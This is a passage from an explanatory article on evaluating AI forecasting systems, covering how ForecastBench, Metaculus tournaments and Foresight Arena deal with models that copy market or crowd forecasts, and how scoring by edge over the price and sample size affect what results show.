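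Copying the market price is also hard to beat on newer questions. *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) compared several search-based systems on 200 ForecastBench market questions from October and November 2025. The price alone had a Brier Index of 81.5, Cassi's system 82.0 and Murphy's agent 83.8. These numbers are far above 70.93 because the questions were easier. None of the systems was significantly better than the price. The paper's first version, in April, reported a significant lead for Murphy's agent, but the lead was not significant in the revised analysis.

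### When models learn the human forecast afterwards

In these tests the price was in the prompt from the start, so it's hard to tell how much it changed each model's forecast. *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues, 2024), which compared twelve models with a human crowd, tested this directly in its second part. In late 2023, the researchers gave GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now very old models, the same 31 live Metaculus questions, three times each, and asked for a range of probabilities. They then told the model the median human forecast and asked it to revise its range as it saw fit. The prompt said that a single forecaster rarely beats the crowd, but it also warned against relying on the crowd too much.

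Seeing the human median forecast improved GPT-4's Brier score from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude 2's from 0.22 to 0.15, with the midpoint of each range taken as the forecast. Averaging each model's first forecast with the human median would have done better, scoring 0.13 for GPT-4 and 0.14 for Claude 2. The differences are small but statistically significant.

The models revised their forecasts more when they had started further from the human median, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.87 between the starting gap and the size of the revision. Schoenegger and colleagues count this as some evidence of sensible updating, but concede that the models may just have been doing what the prompt seemed to call for. The correlations don't show whether the revisions were large enough, since a model that always moved a tenth of the way towards the median would have a correlation of exactly 1.

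Copying the human median might also have beaten the plain average. The results don't include a score for the median alone, but the rule that an average's error is the mean error minus the variance gives a rough estimate. For two forecasts, the variance is the square of half the gap between them. If GPT-4's first forecasts were typically 20 points from the median, the variance would be 0.01. The average forecast scored 0.13, so the mean of the two Brier scores would be 0.14. Since GPT-4 scored 0.17, the human median would have scored about 0.11.

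By the same calculation, the human median alone would beat the plain average if the typical gap was less than about 28 points for GPT-4 and 40 points for Claude 2. Gaps that small are plausible, though the published averages aren't enough to confirm them. If the gaps were that small, either model's best use of the human forecast would have been to submit it unchanged.

### Is it a mistake to follow the price?

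The case for following the price is that it's usually good evidence. In the running example, an AI that ignores the crowd forecast scores 0.21 when it could have scored 0.143. Somebody who wants the most accurate probability has no reason to prefer an AI that discards that information. Some superforecasters used the prices too.

Copying the crowd can be the best choice. If an AI in the example has no evidence of its own and the crowd's forecast is 80%, the AI should also forecast 80%.

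*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) tested models on markets about whether certain words would come up in companies' earnings calls. Telling the model to treat the market probability as a baseline to evaluate made its forecasts better calibrated, particularly when the price was far from both 0% and 100%. Combining the resulting forecast with the market price improved accuracy further. This was a backtest on one unusual type of market, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Murphy's agent could look up the last 60 days of prices on Polymarket and Manifold questions. This history might have helped it judge how far to trust the latest price, but it seemed to add nothing to ordinary web search.

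Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* takes the opposite view. It describes some AI systems as "copying the answer key" and argues that their scores are no evidence of their own forecasting ability. It also says it would be surprising if other entrants weren't fetching live prices just before the deadline, but offers no direct evidence that they are.

A price is a fallible estimate, so comparing it to an answer key, which contains the outcomes, goes too far. The price scored about 0.10 on the questions the superforecasters answered. The comparison also implies that the models relied too much on human forecasts, but in most of these experiments they seem to have relied on them too little. ForecastBench's own models would have scored better if they had changed the price less, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 would probably have scored better if they had moved further towards the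 human median.

But Good Judgment is right that a score earned this way is weak evidence of how an AI would do without a price. *AIA Forecaster* also warns that access to prices can hide important differences between systems. Suppose a company wants to know whether a supplier will go bankrupt, and there is no market on the question. In the running example, the AI that works alone still has an expected score of 0.21. With no price to copy, the copier can only answer 50%, so its score worsens from 0.16 to 0.25. If the company had chosen between them by their scores on market questions, it would have picked the copier, which is the worse forecaster here.

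## Tests that hide the human forecasts

To test how well an AI would do on a question like the supplier's bankruptcy, a tester has to hide the crowd forecast from the AI. This is difficult because the AI still needs to read the news, as any forecaster does.

### Banning tools and blocking websites

The crudest method is to give the AI neither a price nor a search tool, as on ForecastBench's baseline board. But banning search removes much more than the crowd forecast. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that AIA Forecaster's Brier score became 3.6 times as high in a live test when its developers turned search off. The system had scored 0.1002 on 64 live markets with search, so its score without search would be about 0.36. That is worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%, so the system was often confidently wrong, presumably because it took old facts for current ones. A test like this mostly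 measures how out of date the model's knowledge is, and the model may still remember old crowd forecasts from its training data.

How much accuracy a bot loses under a ban on search probably depends on the questions. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that all used DeepSeek-R1 but had different search setups. The bot that did no research scored lower than the one that used AskNews, but their confidence intervals overlapped.

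If testers block only the market websites, as AIA Forecaster's developers did in their backtest, the AI can still read any news stories that quote a market price. A stricter filter could remove every article that mentions odds, but the AI would also lose the other information in those articles. Testers also need to control the AI's search tool to block anything, which they can't do in an open contest where outside developers run their own systems.

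### Metaculus's private tournament

Metaculus lets developers use any tools but hides the human opponents' forecasts. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes the spring 2026 round, which had 173 bots and 297 scored questions. The questions included whether OpenAI would file to go public before March 15 and what the average US petrol price would be in April. Metaculus opened a new question every two hours, day and night, and closed it 90 minutes later.

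Ten Pros answered 99 of the 297 questions in a private tournament. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half. Only the forecasts in place when a question closed counted, so neither side could gain from later news. Neither group could see the other's forecasts.

In the first round, in 2024, Metaculus gave bots a longer window of 24 hours and hid its own crowd forecast during that time. The shorter window, an hour and a half at an arbitrary time of night, makes it harder for developers to break the rules by helping their bots. It also leaves little time for people elsewhere to start forecasting a question that Metaculus wrote for the tournament, but it doesn't stop bots from reading forecasts in a market that already exists.

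For the main comparison, Metaculus combines the ten Pros into one team and ten bots into another, taking each team's median forecast on yes-or-no questions. It chose the ten bots by their scores on questions that only bots answered. If it had used the questions that both groups answered, the bot team would have included bots that happened to be lucky on those questions. In spring, choosing by the bot-only questions put laertes and nostreambot on the team instead of cassi and jonahSingerbot, which finished in the top ten over the whole tournament but did worse on those questions.

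On a yes-or-no question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

100 × ln(b / p),

where b is the probability that the bot team gave to what actually happened and p is the probability that the Pro team gave to it. Zero is a tie, a negative score means that the Pros did better, and 100 points equal one nat. Suppose the bots say 70% and the Pros say 80%. If the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.7/0.8) = −13.4. If it doesn't, they score 100 × ln(0.3/0.2) = +40.5. If the true chance is 80%, the bots' expected score is 0.8 × (−13.4) + 0.2 × 40.5 = −2.6, so this 10-point error costs them 2.6 points per question on average.

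In the running example, the AI that works alone would average −11 against the crowd, and a forecaster who always answers 50% would average −19.

### Six rounds of results

Metaculus has published six of these comparisons. The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate based on Wilson's two-sided p-value of 0.935 for that round.

| Round | Bot team's average score against the Pros | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
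| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.0 |

The bots seem to get worse over the first four rounds, but the intervals are wide and the questions changed. The 2024 rounds had only yes-or-no questions. The 2025 rounds added numeric and multiple-choice questions, on which Metaculus says the Pros' lead tends to be larger. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bot team's score rose from −14.8 in the second quarter of 2025 to −2.51 in spring 2026, a big improvement in about nine months.

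The summer result looks even closer to a tie than the spring one, but it is less precise. The two results differ by about one point, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The narrow spring interval means the two teams usually gave similar forecasts. The intervals imply that the head-to-head score had a standard deviation of about 42 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 and about 18 in spring 2026. Even with the smaller spread, Metaculus would need around 1,300 questions to measure the gap to within one point, which would take more than four years at 99 questions a round and three rounds a year.

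The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but the share of questions won is a poor guide to which team is more accurate. Many of the bots' wins were larger, which can happen when one side's forecasts are simply more extreme. Suppose that on a series of questions the Pros say 5%, the bots say 10%, and the events happen 7% of the time. The Pros win 93% of the questions by 5.4 points each and lose the other 7% by 69 points each. On average, they finish only 0.2 points per question ahead.

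The result also depends on selecting only the best bots. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the Pros. In spring, the top bot alone scored −4.51, while teams of two to ten bots all scored close to −2.

Metaculus also ranks the Pros and bots as individuals on the shared questions. In spring, nine of the ten Pros finished above every bot, and in summer four did. These rankings use total points, so a bot that skips questions falls behind. One of Preseen's two bots in the spring top 20 averaged 23.16 points per question, a higher average than six of the Pros had, but it answered only 71 of the 99 questions and finished 15th. Its average may have been partly luck, since the 95% interval ran from 11 to 35.

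### Where the hiding is incomplete

The private tournament hides only the Pros' forecasts. The 2024 rules allowed bots to use public forecasts from other platforms "or on Metaculus itself". Some of the questions also appear on the main Metaculus site, where ordinary users forecast. Metaculus (2026) announced that it would take questions for the summer round from that site and also write new ones. A bot might find a crowd forecast for the exact question it has to answer.

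A market on a similar question can also help a bot. Suppose the bot has to forecast whether OpenAI will file to go public before March 15, and it finds a market that gives a 20% chance of a filing before the end of June. Any filing before March 15 would also count for the June market, so if the June price is about right, the chance of a filing before March 15 can't be much above 20%. The bot has learned this without studying OpenAI.

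It isn't known how often bots look up market prices. Metaculus surveys the developers after each round. Its *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* had 39 respondents in autumn 2025, and its *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best* covered 48 bots from the spring 2026 tournament. The main findings Metaculus draws from these surveys are about the choice of model, research sources and ways of combining forecasts, and don't include a count of bots that looked up market prices.

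In the running example, an AI that switches from its own forecast to the crowd's gains 11 points per question. As a rough calculation, if the bots could do that on a fifth of the questions, their average would rise by 2.2 points, which is more than the gap between them and the Pros in spring 2026. So the bots might have been somewhat further behind the Pros without access to outside forecasts.

But outside forecasts are unlikely to explain most of the improvement since 2025. The bot team gained almost 19 points, more than the 11 it would gain in the example by copying the crowd on *every* question. Bots could already use public forecasts in the earlier rounds, when they lost heavily. Newer systems search better, so they may find more prices, but the Pros could also consult public forecasts and had three days to find them.

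Another gap in the design favours the humans. The Pros could see each other's forecasts and discuss the questions in comments. A Pro with no opinion about the price of petrol could submit the median of the other nine forecasts, which is the kind of copying that the design prevents bots from doing. That makes the ranking of individuals hard to interpret, because each Pro had the help of nine excellent forecasters. Seeing other forecasts matters less for the comparison of teams, where the bots' forecasts are pooled too. But discussion may have improved the Pro team's forecast, for example if one Pro pointed out a detail in the rules that the others had missed.

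### The open Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a contest in which people and bots compete on the same questions and can read the crowd forecast. In September 2026 AI systems took the top two places, the first time an AI had won the Cup. The news agency AFP reported the result in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

The Cup adds about four questions a week, and some stay open for months. The series announcement, *The Metaculus Cup Series Is Live, $5,000 Prize Pool* (christian, 2025), says that the forecasting prizes depend on scores averaged over time, so entrants gain by updating their forecasts. On its main site, Metaculus usually hides the crowd forecast when a question opens and reveals it later, after which entrants can read it and revise their own. On the page for the summer 2025 Cup, Metaculus suggests checking the comments and community forecasts "for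 additional insights".

Copying this crowd forecast would get a high score. Metaculus says its crowd forecast has an average peer score of 14.8, where 0 is average accuracy, and has ranked in the top ten on the site's leaderboard over every two-year period since 2016. A bot in the Cup can also read arguments against the crowd forecast. The 2025 Cup set aside $1,500 of its $5,000 for good comments, including those that point out mistakes in the crowd forecast.

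A large field can make a bot's place in the Cup look better than it is. In the spring 2026 Cup, a simple bot that Metaculus ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed 33rd of 1,130, in the top 3%. But most entrants answered only some of the questions. Among the 54 who answered more than three-quarters of them, the bot was also 33rd, in the bottom half. Specialized systems did much better. One from Preseen came third that spring, and as of August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, with laertes in first.

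A bot that always submits the crowd forecast can't normally win the Cup, because among hundreds of entrants, some will nearly always beat it by departing from the crowd and being right. The winning bot must have departed from the crowd successfully, through skill, luck or both. It could still have started from the crowd forecast on every question and adjusted it, so winning doesn't show how well it would do without that forecast.

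de Neufville, who works with Preseen, says that results like these are closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. The human side isn't free of AI either. The general rules of Metaculus let people use AI tools as long as the final forecasts reflect their own decisions.

In the private tournament, bots came close to the Pros in spring and summer 2026 without being able to read the Pros' forecasts. This makes it less likely that bots did well in the Cup only because they could read the crowd's forecasts. One bot, laertes, was on the spring team and was leading the summer Cup in August.

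### Questions that no crowd has forecast

A tester doesn't need to hide anything if no human forecast exists, as with most of ForecastBench's dataset questions.

In Karger and colleagues' first comparison with humans, in 2024, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.118 on these questions (lower is better), Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.138, and the general public's median forecast 0.153. On the market questions, which make up the other half of the benchmark, the public scored 0.089, much better than Claude's 0.133 when it was not given the market price. This was partly because the public could see the prices.

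The dataset questions also suit a forecaster that is good at looking up numbers. For example, one question is whether riots in the Philippines will exceed their recent average. A few very violent months can pull the average up, so that most months are below it. If the count was above average in only 13 of the past 36 months, 36% is a better forecast than a guess of 50%. If the future resembles the past, the expected Brier score is 0.23 for the 36% forecast and 0.25 for the guess. The gain on each question is small, but a program can repeat the calculation for hundreds of questions, while most people would soon get tired of it.

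De Neufville thinks this is AI's main advantage over people. An AI can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take de Neufville a week, so it can use historical frequencies where a person would have to rely on judgement. Some evidence suggests that using historical frequencies helps bots. In Metaculus's autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the top 15 prize winners said they calculated them rigorously, compared with 7% of the bottom half. The survey tested many such features, though, so some would have looked important by chance.

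The spring 2026 tournament fits the same pattern. The bot team beat the Pros by 3.47 points on numeric questions, such as the petrol price, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice ones. Metaculus warns against reading much into these figures because there were only 27 numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones. Bots also have technical advantages on numeric questions. Some developers raised their scores by placing all the probability on whole numbers, which people can't easily do with the website's controls. Metaculus now converts such questions to a different format when it notices the problem.

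Good Judgment argues that ForecastBench's market questions are often really dataset questions. For example, sports databases can settle whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, and climate records can settle whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record. But a question that a database can settle afterwards isn't necessarily easy to forecast. Before the World Cup, no database contained the number of goals Messi would score. The July question supports the argument better, because by the middle of the month the daily temperatures have probably largely determined the answer. Good Judgment is right that neither question resembles the unprecedented political crises its clients ask about.

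Some dataset questions also have an implicit crowd forecast. Traders in share options are in effect betting on a share's price on a given date, so option prices imply a probability that the share will rise above a certain level. An AI with access to these prices could use that probability to answer a ForecastBench question about the same share. Questions about riots in the Philippines have no comparable forecast, so they are a cleaner test of what an AI can do without human forecasts, though they mainly test what it can do with a table of past figures.

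### What a good score supports

A good score on dataset questions is evidence that an AI can find past figures and calculate sensible probabilities from them. It is weaker evidence that the AI can judge whether two governments will sign a treaty, because there may be few useful precedents.

Metaculus's private tournament covers a wider range of questions, and its 2026 results are good evidence that a team of the best bots is about as accurate on them as a team of Pros. Even the lower end of the spring interval, −4.87, isn't a large gap. The bots would get that score if they gave 76% to things that happened when the Pros gave 80%. The bots can't have copied the Pros, but public forecasts may have helped them somewhat.

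A head-to-head score of zero means the bots tied with the Pros, but it doesn't show whether adding the bots' forecasts would improve the Pros' forecast. Suppose an AI ties with the crowd in the running example, with an expected Brier score of 0.16 each. If the AI relies on the same evidence as the crowd, combining the two forecasts gains nothing. If it has separate evidence that is also right 80% of the time, combining them improves the expected score to about 0.118.

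For the company worried about its supplier, the private tournament is more relevant than a score on ForecastBench's market questions, because the bots did well without being given a market price. But most of Metaculus's questions are about events in the news that are settled within a few months. If the supplier is a small private firm that no newspaper covers, the AI will have much less to read than the bots had in the tournament, and its forecast could be considerably worse.

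## Tests that show the price and score improvement on it

A tester can give every forecaster the crowd forecast, instead of hiding it, and score only their improvement on it. The AI can then search without restriction, because finding a market price gives it no advantage. Each forecaster's improvement, or edge, is the crowd forecast's Brier score minus the forecaster's own on the same questions.

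In the running example, the edges are as follows.

| Forecaster | Expected Brier score | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Combines both kinds of evidence correctly | 0.143 | +0.017 |
| Copies the crowd | 0.16 | 0 |
| AI alone | 0.21 | −0.05 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | −0.09 |

Edge removes the reward for copying, but it still ranks the copier above the AI that works alone, even though only the latter has its own evidence.

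*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), a benchmark design that calls edge the "Alpha Score", gives an example with a single question. The market is at 60%, the AI forecasts 80%, and the event happens. The market's squared error is 0.16 and the AI's is 0.04, so the AI's edge is +0.12. If the event had not happened, the errors would have been 0.36 and 0.64, for an edge of −0.28. If the true probability is 80%, the AI's expected edge is 0.8 × 0.12 − 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.04.

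More generally, if the true chance is q, the price is b and the forecast is p, the expected edge is

(b − q)² − (p − q)².

The part of the Brier score that comes from the event's own uncertainty, q(1 − q), is the same for the forecaster and the price, so it cancels when the two are compared. The forecaster therefore has the better expected score when its forecast is closer to the true chance than the price is. If the price is within five percentage points of the true chance, even a forecaster who knows that chance exactly has an expected edge of at most 0.0025.

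Forecasters can't change the price they are compared with, so their best strategy is still to report what they believe. For an AI with no evidence of its own, that means submitting the price, which earns a score of zero.

### Market scoring rules

The economist Robin Hanson designed a way to pay forecasters using the same subtraction. Under a market scoring rule, forecasters take turns revising one public probability. After the event, each receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the forecast they replaced. A forecaster who leaves the probability unchanged gets nothing, and one who makes it worse has to pay. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call the log-score version the theoretical foundation for platforms such as Polymarket.

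The Brier score works too. Suppose the sponsor in the running example starts the market's probability at 50%, which has an expected score of 0.25. The crowd moves it to 80% or 20% and earns 0.09 on average. A copier then earns 0, and an AI that correctly adds its own evidence earns 0.017. The intermediate scores cancel, so the sponsor pays in total the difference between the first forecast's score and the last one's, here 0.107 on average. This total can never exceed 0.25 per question, however many people take part.

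The payment depends on who forecasts first. If the AI had moved the probability before the crowd did, it would have earned 0.04, and the crowd would then have earned 0.067 for adding its evidence. The AI earns less for the same evidence when the probability already reflects the crowd's.

AI benchmarks usually simplify this by comparing every entrant with the same price. If ten entrants find the same news story that traders missed, each gets full credit, while Hanson's rule would pay only the first.

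### How ForecastBench subtracts the price

ForecastBench originally ranked forecasters by plain Brier scores, which was fair only while everyone answered the same questions. This changed as new models arrived, and Bastani and colleagues note that GPT-4.5 had no questions in common with the superforecasters, who took part in July 2024. They therefore introduced a difficulty adjustment, which measures the difficulty of market questions by the market's Brier score.

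For each question on the tournament board, the program takes the forecaster's squared error and subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date, then averages the differences. This average is edge with the sign reversed, so a negative number means the forecaster did better than the market. The program then adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions and converts the total to the Brier Index.

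According to Dominus, the Forecasting Research Institute subtracted the full market score so that a forecaster would rank above the market only by outperforming it. The institute also tested the method on simulated forecasters whose true skill it knew. The method's rankings correlated at 0.91 with the true order, compared with 0.81 for peer scores and 0.64 for plain Brier scores.

According to conference slides from ForecastBench (2025), the benchmark previously scored market questions against the latest crowd forecast until the questions settled. This would have made edge hard to interpret, because a forecaster could gain on unsettled questions only by predicting where the crowd would move, even if the crowd later turned out to be wrong. Dominus's analysis uses only settled questions.

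Once the price's own score has been subtracted, it's easy to work out what a copier would get. Somebody who submitted the price from the due date would have an adjusted score of exactly zero. In August 2026 the pool average was 0.076935, so that copier's index would have been

(1 − √0.076935) × 100 = 72.26.

The supplied price is about ten days older and has a Brier score 0.0076 higher. Adding this difference to the pool average gives a Brier score of 0.0845 and an index of 70.93. Dominus calculated both baselines, which ForecastBench did not show on its leaderboard.

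| Forecaster, August 2026 | Edge over the due-date price | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | +0.0220 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | +0.0173 | 75.6 |
| Copying the due-date price | 0 | 72.26 |
| Copying the supplied price | −0.0076 | 70.93 |

In April, when the superforecasters scored 80.3, Good Judgment put the best AI at 75.8. Copying the due-date price would have scored 76.31 that month, slightly better than the best AI.

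By August the superforecasters' lead over this baseline had shrunk from 3.99 index points to 3.34, although their edge was the same. The pool of settled questions had become harder, and because the index uses a square root, the same edge gives fewer points in a harder pool. Edge isn't affected in this way, which is a good reason to quote it alongside the index.

### Why the ranking stays the same

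If all forecasters answer the same questions, ranking them by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score. A forecaster's edge is A − B, where A is the price's Brier score on those questions and B is the forecaster's. Since A is the same for everyone, a lower B means a higher edge.

Ranking models by edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, so it doesn't move models that copy the market price down the leaderboard. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* checked this on 25 ForecastBench rounds and found the same order every time. In the July 2024 round, the version of GPT-4o that ranked first by Brier score also ranked first by edge, at −0.030. It had the price in its prompt, and it came first because it lost the least by departing from that price.

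An edge of zero means that a forecaster scored the same as the price, so GPT-4o's negative edge shows that even the leading model did worse than the price. Of the 273 entries on the tournament board in August 2026, 204 had a market index at or below the baseline for copying the supplied price, and 239 were at or below the baseline for the due-date price.

The proof doesn't apply when forecasters answer different questions. The same paper lists 23 superforecasters who each answered their own set of at least 20 market questions. One had the fourth-best Brier score, 0.050, but an edge of only 0.003, because the price's Brier score on that person's questions was 0.053. Another ranked 15th with 0.100 but had the highest edge, 0.071. The price's score on those questions was 0.171, so they were much harder.

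Subtracting the price therefore affects ForecastBench's rankings across rounds, because the price is used to estimate how hard each round's questions were. This usefully corrects for the choice of questions, but it doesn't change a copier's place relative to others in the same round.

### The analysis of 527 entries

Dominus calculated the edge of every ForecastBench entry with at least 50 settled market questions, excluding reference and dummy models. There were 527 such entries as of August 11, 2026. To see how much of each edge might be luck, Dominus drew a new set of questions at random from those the entry had answered, allowing repeats, and recalculated the edge. Repeating this 2,000 times shows how much the edge would vary with a slightly different mix of questions.

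After correction for multiple testing, 442 of the 527 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better. Cassi's system (95% interval 0.0055 to 0.0403) and the superforecaster median (0.0016 to 0.0354) came closest, and each would have been significantly better than the price if tested alone.

The correction is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which is designed to keep false positives to 5% of the results it accepts. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, the second with twice that, the third with three times that, and so on. Cassi's p-value of 0.004 was about 40 times the threshold for the smallest p-value, and the superforecasters' 0.017 was about 90 times the threshold for the second smallest.

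A single system, however good, could not have passed this test on its own. With 2,000 random draws, the smallest p-value Dominus could obtain was 0.0005, and that counted as significant only if at least six entries reached it. The limit didn't change the result in August, since no entry came close to 0.0005, but "none of 527" is weaker evidence against the best systems than it sounds.

Luck could explain these results, so there is still good reason to be strict. About 90 entries remain after excluding those that clearly lost to the price. If none of them had a real edge, a test with a 2.5% error rate would pick out 2.2 of them by chance on average, and it picked out two. Cassi's system had the best result, an edge of about 0.022 with a standard error of about 0.009. If 90 independent entries had no true edge and the same standard error, the best of them would also show an edge of about 0.022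 on average. This calculation is rough because many entries are variants of one another, so there were fewer than 90 independent chances.

Dominus argues that Cassi and the superforecasters should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out three weeks earlier. This is convincing for the superforecasters, who qualified through tournaments held before they saw any of these questions, but less so for Cassi. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi's system in July because it had just become the first to rank above the superforecasters on market questions, and much of the data behind that ranking is also in the August analysis. Any luck in the shared data that helped Cassi earn the ranking would also improve its August result. Questions that settled after the July announcement would give a cleaner test.

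The counts of 442 and zero come only from this analysis by the pseudonymous "Dominus", although Dominus published the method and code. Where the analysis can be compared with ForecastBench's own documents, the two agree. Bastani and colleagues confirm that the market's Brier score sets the difficulty of market questions and that the supplied price is typically ten days old. Kučinskas and colleagues give the same formula for the index. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, which would replace the human figures.

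*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) reports results by date for the backtest in which no system significantly beat the price on market questions. Murphy's agent was 0.1 index points behind the price on the 100 questions from the first date and 5.1 points ahead on the 100 from the second, two weeks later. Grok 4.20 was 1.9 points behind on the first date, and Foresight-32B was 0.6 points behind on the second.

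When market and dataset questions counted equally, Murphy's agent significantly beat a non-AI baseline that used the market price for market questions and historical frequencies for dataset questions. But the agent's significant gain came from the dataset questions, which had no crowd forecast to beat. A claim that an AI "beats the crowd baseline" can therefore be true of a whole benchmark even if the AI hasn't been shown to beat the crowd on the market questions.

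### Which price to subtract

Dominus describes the 442 entries as worse than the price they were shown, but the calculation compares them with the price on the due date. An entry that copied the price it was shown would have an edge of −0.0076 and, with enough questions, would be counted as worse. Some of the 442 may therefore have done no worse than the price they were shown.

The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the newer, due-date price because tournament entrants have tools. An entrant that can search may look up a current price, so comparing its forecasts with an older price would be too generous. But the due-date price includes ten days of news that a model with no search tool could not have seen.

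The superforecasters' lead over the market price may depend heavily on how old the price is. On 56 questions from their round, *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* gives a Brier score of 0.087 for their median forecast and 0.131 for the price. Their lead is therefore 0.044, compared with 0.017 in Dominus's analysis. The human score is almost the same in both, so most of the difference comes from the price. The most likely explanation is that the paper used the older price supplied in the superforecasters' question sheets. If so, more than half of their apparent lead over that price disappears when they are compared with the market on the day their forecasts were due.

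That would be an unusually large penalty for a price ten days out of date, about four times the average across ForecastBench. The forecasts were due on July 21, 2024, the day Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race and eight days after a gunman shot Donald Trump at a rally. Prices on any election questions could easily have become inaccurate in that time.

*Foresight Arena* narrows the gap by using the Polymarket price at the moment forecasts are due. Its standard AI agent can look up recent prices and by default makes its forecast in the last ten minutes before the deadline. Each agent submits a cryptographic code that fixes its forecast without revealing it, then reveals the forecast after the deadline, so agents can't copy each other. They can still copy the market, but their edge over it will then be very close to zero.

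### Questions that are almost settled

About half the questions in ForecastBench's market pool are near-certain, and these leave little room to improve on the market price. If the price is 2% and the true chance is 1%, a forecaster who knows the true chance has an expected edge of 0.0001. A system with an edge of 0.03 on the other questions and none on the near-certain ones would have an average edge of about 0.015. Adding more near-certain questions would lower that average even if the system's ability stayed the same.

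An AI can lose more than it can gain on such questions. If it says 10% when both the price and the true chance are 2%, its expected edge is −0.0064. To offset that, it would need to correct an eight-point error in the price on another question. AI systems that avoid extreme forecasts will often reduce their edge this way.

Dominus grouped the 423,396 settled forecasts by how far the price was from 50%. The average entry did best relative to the market when the price was closest to 50%. Its edge there was 0.035 higher than in the group farthest from 50%, a difference twice the size of the superforecasters' lead. Among the 90 strongest entries, the difference was only 0.013. So two equally skilled forecasters can have different edges if one of them forecasts more questions with prices near 50%.

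This barely affected the comparison with the superforecasters, even though they answered a different mix of questions from the AI systems. When Dominus adjusted for the mix, the superforecasters' edge rose from 0.0173 to 0.0179. They had more questions than usual in the middle groups and fewer at the near-certain end, and the two effects nearly cancelled.

### How many questions it takes

Small edges are hard to tell apart from luck. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the edge on one question is

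(b − x)² − (p − x)² = b² − p² − 2(b − p)x.

Only x is uncertain, so the variance is 4q(1 − q)(b − p)². It is zero for a forecaster who copies the price, and answering more questions teaches them nothing about their own skill. The variance grows as the forecast moves further from the price.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov use this to estimate how many questions a test needs. They assume that events have a 50% chance, that the forecaster is typically 15 points from the price, and that the test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge. Detecting an edge of 0.02 then takes about 350 questions, 0.01 takes 1,400 and 0.005 takes 5,600. Their leaderboard illustrates the problem, though its results are simulated and don't measure the real models named on it. Three simulated forecasters given better information than the market had edges of 0.003 to 0.005 after 350 questions, and none was statistically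 significant.

The estimate for small edges is probably too pessimistic. If a forecaster's changes to the price are right on average, the expected edge is the average square of those changes. An edge of 0.01 then means typical changes of 10 points, and at 10 points the test needs about 620 questions. Questions with chances far from 50% also have less random variation. But real questions are often related, so 620 of them may provide less information than 620 independent questions would.

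The superforecasters' edge rests on 57 settled questions. Judging by the width of their interval, the test would need about 90 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting an edge of 0.0173. They narrowly pass or narrowly miss the test, depending on how strictly one corrects, which is about what one would expect if the edge were real but there were too few questions.

Comparisons between AI systems run into the same difficulty. FutureSearch tested its own system and several language models on about 1,900 questions. The scores of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 differed by 0.0005, far too little to show which is better. FutureSearch's system led the best single model by 0.010, give or take 0.003. The margin of error would be much larger with only a few dozen live questions, which supports FutureSearch's conclusion that so few can't separate two competent systems.

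In Murphy's backtest, differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores. Taking the difference between two forecasters' scores on each question removes most of the variation due to difficulty. Edge has the same advantage because it always compares the forecast with a price for the same event.

### What a positive edge supports

If an AI has a positive edge over an up-to-date price on several hundred questions, and nobody selected it for its results on those questions, it very probably improved on that price. A high Brier ranking alone can't support that conclusion. But the improvement may not come from insight into the events.

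Some of the improvement may come from correcting predictable errors in prices. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov show that a forecaster can beat the market by better separating events that happen from those that don't, or by being better calibrated. For example, if events priced at 5% happen only 2% of the time, a program that replaces every 5% with 2% gains an edge without reading any news. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* reports that recalibrating the price improved its Brier score from 0.056 to 0.047. The paper calls this 0.009 improvement modest, but it is about half of the superforecasters' edge in Dominus's analysis. The two numbers may not cover the same questions, so they don't show that half of that edge came from recalibration.

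An AI can also gain an edge over one crowd by copying a better one. The Metaculus forecast was considerably more accurate than Manifold's in the 2023 Astral Codex Ten contest, and ForecastBench takes questions from both. An AI could therefore beat the Manifold price on a question by copying a Metaculus forecast for it. To rule this out, a tester would have to subtract the score of the best crowd forecast available anywhere at the deadline, or at least report edge separately for each platform.

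A zero or negative edge doesn't rule out useful evidence either, since the AI that works alone in the running example could still improve the crowd's forecast.

The company worried about its supplier would learn more from a system's edge than from its ordinary score on market questions. If a system with a true edge of 0.017 from its own evidence could find equally good evidence about the supplier, it would score 0.21 in the running example with no market to copy, while the copier would score 0.25.

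## Measuring what the AI adds to the crowd

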